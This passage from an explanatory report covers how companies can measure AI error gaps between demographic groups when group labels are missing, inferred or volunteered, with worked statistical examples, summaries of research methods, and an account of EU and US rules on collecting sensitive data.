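The company can instead use half of each user's recordings to pick the worst-served fifth and the other half to measure their error. In this example, that gives the correct answer of 10%. When users' true error rates differ, this method tends to underestimate the worst-served fifth's error, because some of the users picked were just unlucky in the first half. The true CVaR should therefore lie between the two estimates, apart from sampling error.

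### Groups inferred from names, places or images

A company can guess users' groups from information it already has and compare the error rates of the inferred groups. Wrong guesses mix the groups together. Let q be the share of people labeled as minority who really belong to the minority, and r the share of people labeled as majority who also belong to it. If the mislabeled people have the typical error of their true group, then

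measured gap = (q − r) × true gap

For example, a system might have 1,000 users, with 200 in a minority that has a 30% error rate and 800 in a majority that has a 5% error rate. A tool labels 200 people as minority and is right about 160 of them, so q is 0.8. The 800 people it labels as majority include the other 40 minority members, so r is 40/800, or 0.05. The tool labels 92% of users correctly, but the measured gap is 18.75 points instead of 25. If only 20 of the 1,000 users were in the minority and the tool mislabeled each group at the same rate as before, most of the people it labeled as minority would belong to the majority, and the measured gap would be about 6 points.

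A company that knows q and r can divide by their difference to recover the true gap, but only if the mislabeled people are typical of their group. Suppose that half of the 200 minority users have a 50% error rate and half have 10%, so that the average is still 30%. A second tool finds only 100 of them and never mislabels anyone from the majority:

| Minority members the tool finds | Measured minority error | Measured error for everyone else | Measured gap |
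|---|---|---|---|
| A random half | 30% | 7.8% | 22.2 points |
| The worse-served half | 50% | 5.6% | 44.4 points |
| The better-served half | 10% | 10% | none |

Tools that identify group members seldom find a random sample of the group. The ZIP code method of Dheram and colleagues, for example, finds only people who live in areas dominated by one demographic category, and these people may speak differently from members of the same group who live elsewhere.

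#### Limits that hold for any pattern of mistakes

*Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) derives a limit on how far an error rate in the true group can differ from the rate in the inferred group, whichever people the tool mislabels. The limit is the total variation distance γ, the largest difference between the two groups in the probability of any event. If the two groups are the same size, γ is no larger than the share of true members whom the tool mislabels.

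The first tool above mislabels 40 of the 200 minority users, so γ is at most 20%. The measured error for the users it labels as minority is 25%, so the true minority error lies between 5% and 45%. Without any labels, the company would know only that the 1,000 users had an average error of 10%, which allows a minority error from zero to 50%. A tool that labels 92% of people correctly therefore narrows the range very little, unless the company makes assumptions about which people it mislabels.

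Wang, Guo and colleagues also propose two ways to train a model that meets a fairness requirement, such as equal approval rates, on the true groups. One uses DRO to enforce the requirement for every distribution within distance γ of each inferred group. This can constrain the model more than necessary. The other gives each person a probability of belonging to each group, which may depend on the inferred label, the true outcome and the model's prediction. It then enforces the requirement for the worst probabilities that match the tool's known error rates. The developer can estimate those rates from a small data set with both true and inferred labels. The inferred label can describe a different trait, such as country of residence when the group of interest is defined by the language people speak at home.

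In two case studies, both methods met the requirement on the true groups on average, while training directly on the inferred groups did not. The second method builds on criteria that Kallus and colleagues designed for auditing finished models, so a company could use the same criteria to monitor a model without retraining it.

#### Predicting patients' traits from X-rays

Bhosale, Wasi and colleagues (2026), in *FairLLaVA*, train models to write reports on medical images while removing information about patients' age, sex and race from the models' internal representations. The method needs these traits for training and evaluation but not when the model is in use. Many clinical data sets lack them, so the researchers tested whether existing software could predict them. They applied predictors trained on two sets of chest X-rays to two others, MIMIC-CXR and PadChest:

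| Trait and measure | MIMIC-CXR | PadChest |
|---|---|---|
| Sex (AUC) | 0.955 | 0.984 |
| Age (average error) | 7.0 years | 6.2 years |
| Age group (correctly predicted) | 72.7% | 80.2% |
| Race (AUC) | 0.890 | not reported |

Bhosale and colleagues' conclusion that software can predict missing traits reliably is reasonable given the results for sex, but less so for age group. If the software mislabels 27% of the patients in each age group, then under the method of Wang, Guo and colleagues, each group's true score could differ from its measured score by up to 27 points out of 100. The standard model LLaVA-Rad had a gap of 16.9 points between its best- and worst-served age groups, measured with recorded ages on GREEN, a score that counts clinically significant mistakes. Predicted ages would probably reveal some of that gap, but this isn't guaranteed.

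The figures for race are harder to use. An AUC of 0.89 means the software usually ranks patients in the right order, but it does not give the share of patients the software would mislabel. The researchers also tested only the predictions, not a report-writing model trained on them.

### Volunteers and small labeled panels

A company can ask a random sample of its users which groups they belong to. Their answers are much more informative than guesses about every user's group. If the system's error rate is 30% among 200 randomly chosen members of the minority, the standard error of that estimate is about 3 percentage points.

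Chance can still create apparent gaps in small panels. Suppose a company compares five groups of 50 people, with one graded prediction per person, and every group has a true error rate of 20%. The observed error rates of the best and worst groups will differ by about 13 percentage points on average. Bhosale and colleagues had this problem even with recorded traits. One subset of their test data had 2,000 examples, but only 51 were from Hispanic patients and 77 from Asian patients. Fairness scores varied widely when they resampled the data, partly because the gap between the best and worst groups depends on two extreme values.

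A larger sample reduces this error, but not the bias from who volunteers. Suppose again that half of a minority has a 50% error rate and the other half has a 10% rate. If 10% of the first half and 30% of the second half answer the survey, the volunteers' average error rate is 20% instead of the minority's actual 30%, however many people the company surveys. People whom the system often misunderstands may well be less willing to help its maker. The company can compare the error rates of volunteers and non-volunteers, and a large difference is a warning. But similar average rates do not prove that the volunteers from each group are typical of that group.

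#### Combining known and unknown labels

*Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues, 2022) presents Worst-off DRO, a training method that uses the few known group labels without guessing the rest. It estimates the size of each group from the labeled people, considers every way of assigning the unlabeled people that approximately matches those sizes, and trains the model against the assignment with the highest weighted group loss. If the true assignment is among those considered, that loss is an upper limit on the loss group DRO would have with complete labels.

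With N people in total, K of them labeled, the chance that the true assignment is among those considered is at least

1 − 2e^(−2Nε²) − 2e^(−2Kδ²)

Here ε + δ is how far each group's share may differ from its estimate. With 1,000 labeled people and δ at 5 percentage points, the last term is about 1%. A δ of 1 point, which matters if the group makes up only 5% of users, requires 25,000 labeled people to keep the term that low. The guarantee assumes that labels are missing completely at random, which is unlikely when people volunteer them. Lokhande and colleagues suggest allowing a larger difference in the shares when this assumption fails, though that raises the limit. On three image data sets and one table of records, their method improved results for minority groups while preserving overall accuracy.

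The same calculation could serve as an audit, but it would be very cautious. In the example of 1,000 users with 100 errors, suppose the company has group labels for a random 100 users. Of these, 20 are in the minority and account for 6 errors. The other 180 minority members could account for all 90 errors among the unlabeled users, so the upper limit on the minority's error rate is 96/200, or 48%. The estimate from the 20 labeled members alone is 30%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. If the labeled users really are a random sample, this estimate is more useful than the upper limit.

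### Test users from known groups

A company can also recruit people from a group it wants to check, as Veliche and Fung did for their voice command tests at Meta. The company can run both models, one with worst-group training and one without, on the same recordings, so this is the most direct way to find out whether the training helped that group.

Testing both models on the same recordings also makes the comparison more precise. Suppose 400 speakers with the accent each supply one recording. The old model gets 30% wrong and the new one 25%. If exactly one of the models is right on 15% of the recordings, the standard error of the 5-point improvement is about 1.9 points. With a separate set of 400 speakers for each model, it would be about 3.1 points, and the improvement could easily be due to chance.

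The main weakness of a recruited panel is that its members may behave differently from users. People reading prepared sentences in a quiet room may speak more clearly than people giving commands in a moving car. Recruits may also come mostly from an easily reached part of the group, such as university students. The panel therefore measures how the model performs on those speakers and tasks, not how much harm the group experiences in daily use. The company also can't recruit from a group it has not thought of.

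### What the law allows

#### European Union

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of certain sensitive data unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. An annotated version of the EU AI Act's *Article 4a* lists these "special categories" as data on a person's race or ethnicity, political, religious or philosophical beliefs, union membership, health, sex life and sexual orientation, plus genetic data and biometric data used to identify someone. Age and gender are not on the list, though the GDPR's ordinary rules still apply to them. Accent is not on it either, but a record of someone's accent could reveal their ethnic origin.

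The AI Act originally let only providers of high-risk systems process such data to find and correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced that permission with Article 4a, which also covers organizations that use high-risk systems and providers and users of other AI systems and models. According to the CMS *Guide on AI Omnibus* (2026), the European Parliament adopted the regulation on 16 June 2026 and the Council endorsed it on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later.

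The permission applies only where the processing is strictly necessary. An organization must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be effective.
- The organization limits reuse of the data and applies state-of-the-art security and privacy measures, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorized people have access, under strict controls and with documentation.
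- No other party receives or accesses the data.
- The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

These conditions apply in addition to the GDPR's requirements. The regulation ties the permission to the GDPR's exception for a "substantial public interest". The deletion rule could make long-term monitoring difficult, because a company may have to delete its labels before the next version of the model arrives. The ban on access by others could also prevent an outside auditor from examining the labeled records directly.

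In December 2026, Article 4a of the AI Act permits companies to use sensitive data to look for bias, but the Act does not yet require them to look. Providers of high-risk systems will have to examine their data for bias from 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. For systems that are not high-risk, Article 4a expressly creates no such duty.

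The EU's data protection authorities had urged caution about the wider permission. According to the National Law Review, their joint opinion of January 2026 recommended that such processing still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and strong safeguards.

#### United States

US credit rules are stricter about what a lender may ask. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor may not ask about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex in connection with a credit transaction, although US credit rules also require some lenders to ask. The prohibition applies to creditors, so it does not stop the maker of a speech recognizer from asking its users about their background.

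The main exceptions are:

- **Self-tests:** A lender may ask in order to check its own compliance with fair-lending law. It must tell applicants that they don't have to answer and that the law bars it from discriminating based on their answers.
- **Home loans:** A lender must ask about ethnicity, race, sex, marital status and age when someone applies for a loan to buy or refinance their main home.
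- **Business loans:** Certain lenders must collect the ethnicity, race and sex of the main owners of small businesses that apply for credit. The CFPB narrowed this requirement from 30 June 2026, according to the accounting firm KPMG.
- **Other programs and orders:** A lender may collect the information to decide who is eligible for certain special-purpose credit programs, or when a court order or regulator requires it.

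Home loan applicants can decline to state their ethnicity, race and sex. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.13 Information for monitoring purposes*, the lender must then note these, as far as possible, from the applicant's appearance or surname. Even legally required records can therefore contain inferred labels, with the errors described above.

The CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* makes the results of a voluntary self-test legally privileged, which gives lenders some protection when they look for problems. According to the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.15*, if the test shows that a violation is more likely than not, the lender must take corrective action to keep the privilege.

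A recent change gives lenders less reason to run such tests. The CFPB removed the provisions that supported liability for disparate impact, effective 21 July 2026 (Orrick, *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions*, 2026). A practice has a disparate impact when it looks neutral but disproportionately harms a protected group, as a credit model might even without using race or sex. The ban on asking about such traits remains. The National Consumer Law Center describes a pending lawsuit in Washington, DC, that seeks to overturn the changes. Rouzer's *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (2026) reports another, filed in Massachusetts on 29 October.

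### The argument over recording groups

The best argument for recording groups is that serious harm can otherwise stay hidden from the people who could correct it. Obermeyer and colleagues needed records of race to discover that a health algorithm underestimated Black patients' needs. Without records, developers may also assume that small groups always do worst and try to help the wrong patients. When Bhosale and colleagues tested models on MIMIC-CXR, White patients were the largest group, but no model served them best. Black patients almost always had the best results, although there were fewer than half as many of them.

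Leaving a trait unrecorded also doesn't stop a model from using it. If software can usually predict a patient's sex from an X-ray, a diagnostic model can learn the same pattern. Without records of sex, the hospital could not check whether the pattern affected its patients' care.

The best argument against recording is that a company cannot guarantee how anyone will use the records later. A thief could steal them, a new owner could change the privacy policy, or a government could demand them. People can't take back a disclosure of their religion or sexual orientation once it leaks, and those with the most to fear often belong to the groups the measurements are meant to protect. The benefit is less certain, because finding a gap does not mean the company can or will close it. In the NH-Fair benchmark, group DRO left both groups worse off on five of seven data sets, even with correct group labels.

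Inferring people's groups without asking them doesn't avoid this objection. Lokhande and colleagues refuse to infer them because someone could misuse the labels, a wrong label would misrepresent the person, and a correct one would reveal what some people chose to hide.

A company can reduce the risk by using the coin-flip survey of Li and colleagues, in which about half of the answers are random and no single answer reveals a person's group. The coin also makes the wrong answers independent of the model's errors, so the company can correct the measured gap with the formula above. With a 20% minority, q − r is about 0.35, so the survey would show a true gap of 25 points as about 9. With one graded prediction from each of 10,000 users, the corrected gap would have a standard error of about 2 points, compared with 1 point if everyone answered truthfully. The company would still have to name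 the group it is asking about, and people who distrust the company may not take part.

The case for recording every user's group is weak for a speech recognizer, because tests with recruited speakers can show whether the model understands an accent without creating a permanent record of which users have it. The case is stronger for lending and medical care. A test panel can't show which real applicants a lender turned down or which patients missed treatment, and a gap of a few percentage points between groups can deprive many people of a loan or a diagnosis. In these fields, the better policy is to record a few traits for a limited time, keep them separate from the data used for decisions, and require the organization to act on what it finds. EU law now permits much of this, while US rules allow it mainly through self-tests and required monitoring.
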